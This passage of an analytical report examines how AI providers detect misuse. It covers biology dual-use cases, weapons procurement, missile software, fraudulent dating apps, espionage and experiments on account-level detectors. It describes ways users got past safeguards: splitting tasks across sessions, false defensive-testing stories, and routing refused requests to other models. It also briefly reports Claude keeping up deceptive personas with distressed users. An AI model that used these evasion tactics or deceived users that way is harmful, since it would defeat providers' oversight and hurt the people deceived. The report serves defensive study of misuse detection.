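| 2025 executive order | Whether a project might be dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agencies | While projects are under way |
| 2026 policy | The expected result with any agent, the possible harm to society, and the countries and institutions involved | The scientist, the institution, the funding agency and an independent review body | Before funding, and throughout the project |

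The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) had two categories. A project fell into the first if it involved a listed agent, experts would expect more than a trivial chance of one of nine worrying results, and someone could misuse its output, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. The second, stricter category was mainly for work likely to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

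None of these tests concerns the scientist's motives. The policy defines dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes". Reviewers can ignore motives because an enhanced virus could escape or be stolen from a legitimate laboratory.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of it isn't high-risk, according to the Center for Health Security (2025). Universities had already made plans to follow the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines for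 new rules had passed without any being issued.

In the meantime, agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had expressly left the bacterium off its list of agents for the first category, so a change in the definition was enough to make the same kind of research suspect.

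The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and by whether the research could have significant negative consequences for society. It no longer relies on a list of agents. Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes can go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it and advised that it doesn't meet the definition.

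Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the definition, and an official at their institution certifies the application. The independent body should normally finish its review within 90 days. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements that work is not covered. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false statement. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the starting date, but one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180. The earlier suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place, which may not be until January 2027.

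Experts don't agree on what the new definition covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, who also commented on the DNA rules, thinks the government intends the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objects that some of the research now called dangerous has followed strict safety rules for years (ASM, 2026).

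These disagreements are about cases where reviewers have the whole proposal, the scientists' names and three months to think. Scientists on a single project may also call a model hundreds of times, to check a calculation, find an article or shorten a paragraph. The American rules don't require anyone to review those calls.

### Two viruses and Anthropic's strictest checks

The five cases are part of a longer report on misuse that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The report withholds the names of the institutions and countries, along with most technical details. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and says it isn't claiming that they intended harm.

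The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research could help scientists develop vaccines or treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but this combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. The request was connected to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention,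 which hid what its users asked. Much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from the platform's developers, who used Claude for their own work through accounts without zero data retention.

Claude had written much of the platform's code. The developers wanted the platform to take biology requests that Claude would refuse and send them to other companies' models. They described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals, which honest software developers also want to do. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic hasn't said which other model received the chikungunya request or whether that model answered.

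Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit material from the same chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. The wording may have been a disguise or may have been accurate, since scientists also weaken viruses to study them or make vaccines. Anthropic infers that the research had progressed beyond a funding proposal. It cites the case as evidence that its classifiers work well on the subjects they cover, but the classifier stopped only the proposal, not the later editing.

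Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. He still finds gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

In the second case, a researcher outside the US was studying how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease. Bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections but doesn't spread efficiently between humans. Such research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create one. The researcher concealed their location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, on topics such as scientific literature, study design and data analysis.

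All these exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block this kind of work, but it doesn't describe any attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model. It estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, but outsiders can't check this without the messages.

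Anthropic also learned that the researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, that the plan was at an early stage and that the research group probably had samples of the virus. These facts make the project more serious and suggest that the researcher was not a lone amateur. They don't reveal the project's purpose, because they might fit either a public health laboratory or a weapons programme.

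### Three projects that got through

In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research at a state-associated laboratory into orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The researchers wanted to understand how these viruses evade the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of the genes involved makes a virus less harmful. The classifier didn't block the application, which Anthropic attributes to the dual-use nature of the work and its explicit focus on weakening a virus. But a scientist who knows which gene makes a virus harmful can either remove the gene or preserve it.

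This application contained far more context than most sessions do. It set out a hypothesis, methods and plans for what to do if something went wrong, much like the documents that American reviewers receive. Claude had helped write it from beginning to end, but Anthropic still couldn't tell what the research was ultimately for. Task splitting therefore didn't cause the difficulty, and reading more of the scientist's sessions might not have solved it.

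The account also did little to establish the scientist's purpose. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to internet connections shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The shared connections are good evidence against the reseller but weak evidence against the scientist, who may have known nothing about the other accounts.

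The fourth case involved a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and a program for designing new versions of them. The researcher said the goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. That is plausible, since captopril came from snake venom and the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity came from Gila monster venom. But the catalogue also included molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Some of these molecules were derived from toxins that are under export control because they could be used as incapacitating agents.

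Anthropic had learned from the conversations that the work was part of a state-supported programme. International assessments had also raised concerns about this class of toxins in the country concerned. Anthropic adds that the researchers cited articles about the dual use of protein design, which shows that they knew of the risk. The citations are weak evidence of bad intent, since a conscientious scientist would probably cite the same articles.

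In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with largely medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that the World Health Organization treats as a research priority. Claude helped write quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague.

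That instruction is perhaps the most suspicious request in the five cases, because funders normally learn from a progress report what their money paid for. But the researcher may have wanted to protect unpublished results from competitors, or may have had to follow secrecy rules. The U.S. Government policy of 2026 itself directs institutions not to release information that would compromise national security.

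The classifier allowed nearly all the work in the fourth and fifth cases, and Anthropic says this was by design. The company had built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without deciding what the toxins were for.

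American policy might also treat these two projects differently depending on who was doing them. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if the researchers design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will only monitor developments in AI and biology. An American university could therefore use federal money to build the same venom catalogue on a computer, and its scientists might send Claude the same requests.

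### Why Anthropic thinks a classifier is not enough

Anthropic bases a general argument on the venom and toxin cases:

- In highly technical dual-use work, nobody can reliably identify the user's intent.
- The same answer can help to develop a medicine or a poison.
- So a classifier that allows the answer risks helping a poisoner, and one that blocks it stops the drug developer too.
- So the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

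The reasoning is sound as far as the third step. The problem is the same as with the puppy owners and the man with a grudge, and it exists whether or not any of the five projects was part of a weapons programme. If all five were honest, the classifier was wrong to block the chikungunya application and right to allow the last three projects, and if all five served weapons programmes, the reverse is true. The cases therefore can't show how accurate the classifier is. It would have made the same decisions either way, because the text would have been the same.

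But the cases are weaker evidence about what classifiers in general can do. The venom and toxin projects got through because Anthropic had designed its classifier to detect something else. A broader classifier could have blocked them, and the first version of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered most of biology and chemistry, probably would have. Blocking them would also have meant refusing to help with possible medicines.

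Anthropic already accepts a similar drawback for work like the bird flu project, where its stronger models refuse everyone, including honest virologists. Its argument against relying on a classifier alone applies to subjects where the benefit is too large to give up and the potential harm is too large to ignore.

The conclusion that trusted-user programmes are necessary is less well supported. In these five cases, Anthropic had plenty of information besides the text and still couldn't establish the purpose. Checking customers in advance should give it better information about an institution, but may not show what a government will do with the results in ten years. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it already limits its most capable models to approved partners. The conclusion could still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for support from people outside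 the company.

### How much the other clues prove

According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researchers had links to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. Biosecurity experts disagree about how much this proves.

Scientists in a country where Claude is blocked generally have to hide their location to use it at all. If honest and dishonest scientists there are equally likely to hide, learning that one of them did so doesn't change the probability that the work is harmful. An expert who asked not to be named told Gounder that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their colleagues in the US and Europe. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme,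 but that these scientists may just have wanted the best tools for their research and careers.

The military institute is a better clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 gain-of-function projects serve a weapons programme, and that 9 of those 10 take place at military institutes, as do 99 of the other 990. Then 9 of the 108 projects at military institutes serve a weapons programme, or about 8%, compared with 1% of all projects. That is a good reason to investigate a project but a poor basis for accusing anyone. The clue is weaker if military institutes do more legitimate virology than in this example. Koblentz points out that the US military also studies infectious diseases that could endanger its troops.

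Koblentz adds that the pathogens are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious on its own. This argument fits chikungunya and bird flu better than the redesigned toxins. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would examine the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. An AI company could look up some of this if it knew who the scientist was, but governments probably hold most of the evidence about secret weapons programmes.

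Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, was more alarmed. He read Anthropic's report before its release and told Volz that it described "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic doesn't go that far. Weber also thinks the US should deny researchers in Russia, China and North Korea access to these models because those countries continue to develop prohibited weapons. His argument doesn't depend on what the scientists in the five cases intended, and the policy would exclude many honest researchers because of what their governments do.

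Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report in advance. She worries that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate. That is possible, but an honest project would look the same as a disguised one.

### Five cases from one source

All the public evidence about what these scientists asked comes from Anthropic. The company withheld their names because the scientists may be innocent and publicity could put them at risk. This is a good reason, but withholding the names prevents anyone else from looking up the publications and affiliations that Koblentz would want to see. Weber and Monarez could judge from the report how worrying Anthropic's account was, but they couldn't check it against the conversations.

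Anthropic also chose the five cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such projects are. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the company found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and it didn't say how many of the rest had serious dual-use potential. It published no similar count for American or European laboratories. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether dual-use work is more common at the institutions Anthropic distrusts or Anthropic examines those institutions more closely.

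Some press accounts made the evidence sound stronger than it was. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report by McPhillips, describes all 35 research efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Gounder writes that the orthopoxvirus researchers wanted to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences, but Anthropic describes an application focused on weakening the viruses. Gounder, a doctor, had the report to hand, so the mistake shows how easily a short description of such research can reverse its apparent aim.

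Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with detecting the cases and publishing them. His main worry is that the company did so voluntarily, since no US policy requires developers to assess frontier models for biological risks. He wants the government to review the most powerful models (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

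### Scientists who did not know the purpose

Even an honest scientist may be unable to say what her work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme to develop and produce biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

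Suppose one of the junior researchers had been able to ask Claude for help with the statistics in what she believed was a vaccine study. If Claude had asked why she wanted it, she would have told the truth as she understood it. A perfect lie detector would have found no lie, and years of her conversations would have shown the same honest purpose. Her superiors intended the harm, and they might never have used Claude.

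This possibility also makes it hard for an innocent scientist at a state laboratory to remove suspicion, because even a sincere account of her motives cannot settle the matter. Anthropic offers Biopreparat as a historical parallel and has no evidence that any of the five projects resembled it.

American reviewers can partly avoid this problem because they judge what an experiment would produce, whatever the scientist believes. A classifier can judge an application to make a virus more dangerous in a similar way. A catalogue of venom toxins is much harder to judge like this, because the harm or benefit depends on which molecules someone later makes.

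## Weapons, espionage and fraud built from ordinary requests

In the five biology cases, Anthropic couldn't establish what the research was for. It is much surer of the purpose in the four cases below, which involve a buyer for Russian defence customers, a group developing guided weapons, a network of deceptive dating apps and a spying campaign. Many of the requests still looked ordinary, for reasons that varied from case to case. The information that could have exposed the project also varied.

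The first three cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which also contains the biology cases. The fourth comes from a report Anthropic published in November 2025. Nearly all the evidence again comes from Anthropic, which warns that the September cases aren't typical misuse.

### A buyer in Moscow

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand wafers for the kind of solar cells used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably Russian government bodies and defence companies.

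Many of the calls asked for an email requesting a price, a tender document or a list of suppliers. Companies produce these every day, and Anthropic describes the requests as "individually mundane". The emails described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation and asked for delivery to Russia. Those details might make a careful reader curious, but they prove very little.

The manager also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director, which cited the European trade controls, acknowledged that these ruled out direct supply and explained how the goods would reach Russia through another country. Some of these calls revealed the purpose on their own, but a classifier that blocked only them would have stopped the internal briefings and let the emails to suppliers through. To stop the emails, the provider had to connect them with the briefings.

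Refusing one email would also have achieved little, because anyone can write to a supplier. Claude mainly did clerical work, such as collecting prices for about 40 items per tender. In the blocking rule, *H* is tiny for each call even if the whole operation does real damage.

The manager cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers for some orders, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customer was for others. The manager claimed that the magnetic instruments were for civilian biomedical work. A supplier or customs officer may be better placed than an AI company to find out where the instruments went.

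It is also unclear how many of the goods arrived. But the business had gone beyond planning by the time Anthropic banned the account. The manager had won a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit, and had asked for help changing the recipient of an order described as already shipped.

### Guidance software written in pieces

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software that steers and stabilises rockets and missiles. The group had three weapons programmes, one for a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

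A single call might have shown an engineer adjusting an open-source autopilot or running a flight simulation, both of which hobbyist drone builders do. The engineers hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no session showed the group's full intent.

Anthropic connected the work during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, but it doesn't say what first raised its suspicion. That would be useful to know because a blocked request, an unusual login and a government tip would each suggest a different safeguard.

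Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about programmes like this from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic had the questions the engineers asked Claude. The clearest sign that the project had moved beyond computer work was a field test of a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so it may have been able to continue part of the work.

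Even a whole account can be too small a unit to judge. In another case in the report, a team that Anthropic believes to be Russian freelancers was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so even the most careful review of those eight would have found nothing about weapons.

### Dating apps with more than 4,700 invented people

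A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem authentic. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with coins sold in the app.

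In this case, a provider could have read an entire conversation without discovering the fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where customers know they are talking to a machine. In Anthropic's view, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange.

The instructions told Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The operator of a role-play app might want its characters to stay in character, but together these instructions are a good reason to check how the operator advertises the app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. A lack of information therefore can't explain every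 failure.

Linking the sessions would have shown one operator running thousands of similar characters, but a successful companion app does that too. This studio differed in what it told its users. Its developer documentation also described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app, which is hard to explain innocently.

The operation was well established before Anthropic stopped it. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 for each person. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money users lost. It banned the studio's accounts, most of which had links to networks that resell access to Claude from China. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these. Such checks can work without anyone deciding whether a flirtatious message is fraudulent.

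### Spies who claimed to be security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

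Its software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic said each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Companies do hire testers to attack their systems, and a tester might ask for the same scan as a spy.

A hired tester has the system owner's permission. A provider can't confirm this from the request alone, but it could ask to see the contract or contact the owner.

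The account contained other clues. The operation worked on multiple targets at once and, at its busiest, made thousands of requests, several every second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The sustained activity eventually led to detection, but the false story had worked long enough to start the campaign.

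Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some of which reached valuable data. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and there was evidence that the group had already given other teams access to some systems. Claude sometimes hindered the group by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

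Some security researchers were sceptical of the report. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can search for. The report names no victims, gives almost no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and explains the 80 to 90% figure only by citing the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic recommends in the report that defenders use AI, and it sells a product they can use.

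These criticisms mainly weaken the claims about who was responsible and how much Claude did alone. They matter less for judging single calls, since a group can divide its work and lie about it even if people do most of the hacking. Anthropic's September report is somewhat easier to check because, for example, it lists brand names and web domains for the dating apps.

Later reports from Google also make a high degree of automation more plausible. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attack in which AI agents broke into a cloud service, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in bulk, in less than six hours. In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers whose tools worked fast but left obvious traces (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first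 fully automated AI cyberattack*). A ten-day investigation would come far too late to stop a six-hour attack, so automatic checks on each call are still worth having, even if they miss a lot.

### Telling the three causes apart

A harmful project can look harmless when it is split into separate tasks, its stated purpose is false, or context is missing. Some projects in this section involved more than one of these factors.

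| Case | Task splitting | False stated purpose | Context missing from the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Emails, tenders and briefings were separate jobs | Mostly aimed at suppliers | Who finally received the goods |
| Guidance software | Deliberate, across many sessions | The group hid the product | The weapons and the field test |
| Dating apps | Not needed | Mostly aimed at the apps' users | How the studio advertised and sold the service |
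| Espionage | Built into the group's software | Defensive testing for security firms | Whether the targets had agreed |

As with the birthday party and the ring, reading all the requests together can reveal that a task was split up, but it may not reveal a lie. When context is missing, the provider still has to find out what happens to the answers, even if the customer told no lies and left nothing out of the conversation.

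HONESTCUE, Google's name for a piece of malware, is an unusually clear example of missing context. It sends Google's Gemini model a fixed request for a short program and uses the answer to install more malware. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says the request isn't malicious in itself and is unlikely to look malicious without context. A reviewer may have no earlier conversation to read and no cover story to check. Google knew the request's purpose because it had examined the malware that sent it.

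False stories are common too. The same edition describes a Chinese group, APT31, that claimed to be trying out a security tool while it looked for weaknesses in specific American organisations. As in the espionage case, the organisations could have told Google whether they had agreed to a test.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a more ambiguous case. Users had ChatGPT draft emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting American officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. Some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment. But the users wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than Hong Kong, and they wanted the emails to flatter the recipient and stay vague about the work. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit informants but couldn't determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

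OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), concerns opinions that many people sincerely hold. A group of accounts, probably in China, asked for comments and cartoons about data centres raising electricity bills, partly based on reporting by a real regional newspaper. An American angry about her bill might ask for the same cartoon. But the group wanted its comments to sound as if Americans from various backgrounds had written them, and it uploaded a report on its strategy for influencing public opinion and keeping its social media accounts from being detected. OpenAI then found the material on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. Most of the posts attracted little or no response.

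Sometimes a small fact from outside the conversation is enough to connect an account with a known group. OpenAI's October case study *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A classifier that read only the conversations would not have had that address.

Google Threat Intelligence Group said in the May edition of its tracker that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and for solving technical problems. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, which means organising many AI tasks into one operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. A single task may show little sign of orchestration.

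### Refusals and open admissions

Checks on single calls also stopped many requests. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many from the Yemeni group, but the company doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the group's harmful requests were blocked. Google describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week and triggered its safety systems. Gemini didn't comply with the group's attempts to develop capabilities that broke Google's rules. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When a user asked for help designing a system to monitor people's posts, the model gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

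A refusal may not stop the project, though. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this only through the editing request.

Some users made little effort to hide what they were doing. One worker in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Answering the tax question could have been harmless, but the admission was a good reason to examine the account. The same operation generated daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a user building software for suppressing air defences changed the default scenario to 12 targets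 in Taiwan, so a reviewer could see that this was military work without reading several months of conversations.

These users reveal their purpose partly through carelessness, but also because hiding it can make the model less useful. The Moscow manager could get a price request written without mentioning trade controls, but not a briefing on how to avoid them. The scammers couldn't get a report on how much to take from each victim without describing the victims. A single call is more likely to reveal its purpose when the task requires stating it, which translation, debugging and routine emails often don't.

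Published cases probably make users look more careless than they are, because people who write words like "scammer" are easier to catch. They may also leave out requests that a classifier blocked at once, because there is little to report about them.

Blocked requests can still help to expose a project. Suppose a group needs 50 answers and the classifier has an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, including rewordings. The group would need 250 attempts on average to get all 50. The classifier would have failed to stop the group, but it would also have left about 200 blocked requests, which would be hard to overlook in one account. They would be much easier to miss if the group spread them over many accounts, and the May edition of Google's tracker reports that attackers now use automated systems to register and rotate accounts.

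## Experiments that compare judging one session with judging a whole account

Published cases can't show how much a provider gains by reading a customer's sessions together, so several teams ran experiments in 2025 and 2026 to measure it. Their detectors usually caught more projects split across sessions when they could use earlier sessions, but the experiments are weaker evidence about how many innocent customers such a detector would flag.

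### How Magnet combines sessions

*Magnet*, which Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman published in August 2026, makes the most direct comparison. They tested three detectors on 336 scenarios. To create the harmful ones, they had AI agents carry out two projects, phishing and a simple incendiary weapon, one piece per session. On average, models refused less often when a project was split across sessions.

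All three detectors used the same language model and the same lists of the components that a harmful project requires. The per-session detector judges each session separately. The compression detector compares every message with descriptions of the harmful projects, keeps the 20 closest matches across all the user's sessions, and gives one verdict on them.

The third detector, also called Magnet, works in four steps:

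1. Experts list the components of each harmful project.
2. For each session, the model reads only the assistant's answers and fills in a row, with a one for every component they contain and a zero for the rest.
3. The program merges the account's rows. A component gets a one in the merged row if it has a one in any session.
4. The program flags the account when the merged row contains a set share of the components of any project.

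Suppose a project has components A to E, and the program flags an account that has four of them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No session contains more than two components, but the merged row has three after the second session and four after the third, when the program flags the account. A reviewer can see that only E is missing and which sessions supplied the other four. Asking for A again would not change the row, and neither would unrelated sessions, because a one in the merged row is never reset to zero.

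### What the whole history added

*Magnet*'s main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. The per-session detector's precision and recall average 70.4%, but its F1 score is 61.0%.

| Detector | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
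| Per-session | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The counts and Magnet's precision are inferences from the other percentages, which fit an equal split between harmful and harmless cases.

The per-session detector was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the harmful cases. The two methods that used the whole history each caught about 50 more of them, far too many to be chance.

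The evidence that Magnet is better than the compression detector is much weaker, because they differ by only five cases. In another test, the researchers filled 100 harmful histories with repeated messages. Repetition shouldn't affect a merged row, yet Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%, so a difference of three points could easily be noise. But with the most repetition, the compression detector's recall fell to 43%, while Magnet's was 66%. Copies of one message can fill the compression detector's list of 20, whereas Magnet counts each component once.

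*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, also found a benefit from a longer history. The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts. For each user, the detector kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and judged them together. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Judging users instead of single prompts raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model can use the extra text.

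More text can make detection worse. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026), who works at the company Intrinsec AI, compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check requests to a business's AI agent. The comparison used two test sets built for the study, each with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases. In the second, another model had reworded suspicious sessions to make them look innocent. Half the harmless cases resembled attacks, for example because many routine approvals came before one last request.

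| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every session at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading everything at once produced fewer false positives than judging each session separately, but it also caught slightly fewer attacks, even though all the text fitted into the model's input. Reading selected messages gave the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false positives, which suggests that a provider needs both access to the whole account and a good way to select the relevant parts. The numbers are small, and the rewording targeted sessions that the per-session reader had flagged, so that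 reader's drop from 26 to 14 partly reflects how Azarafrooz built the test.

*Magnet*'s compression detector is based on this method, but keeps 20 messages instead of 50. *Magnet* objects that a program can't predict which innocent-looking message will matter later. The paper's own method avoids this problem only for components that experts have already listed.

### Magnet with a realistic base rate

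Half the cases in the *Magnet* test were harmful, a far higher share than a provider would see. If one account in 1,000 were harmful and a provider checked 100,000 accounts with the same error rates, Magnet would catch 75 of the 100 harmful accounts but also flag about 3,570 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 95.5% to about 2%, for the same reason as in the calculation for Fable 5's calls. The 2% estimate depends on only six false positives in the test, so anything from 1% to 5% would be plausible.

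The per-session detector would catch only 45 harmful accounts and flag about 1,780 harmless ones. Magnet would catch 30 more harmful accounts, with about 60 additional false positives for each. Its F1 score would be 4.0%, slightly below the per-session detector's 4.6%, so the ranking in the study may depend on the artificial mix of cases. F1 doesn't measure how much harm the 30 extra accounts might do, so the per-session detector's higher score doesn't make it the better choice.

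The harmless cases also differed from real customers. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and others were failed attempts at the harmful projects. A provider would probably want to know about someone who tried to build a phishing kit and failed, but the test would have counted flagging that person as a false positive. An attempt counted as successful if it met at least half the points on a checklist. Magnet also counts items on a list, so this way of deciding the right answers may have favoured it.

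The test also didn't measure what happens to an honest account over several years. Because Magnet never removes a one from the merged row, the row can only fill up. Suppose each of a programmer's sessions has a 1% chance of containing any given component. After 200 sessions, the row has an 87% chance of containing it. If five components appear independently at this rate, the account has an 86% chance of having at least four of them. A provider could delete old entries to prevent this, but anyone working slowly enough would then avoid detection.

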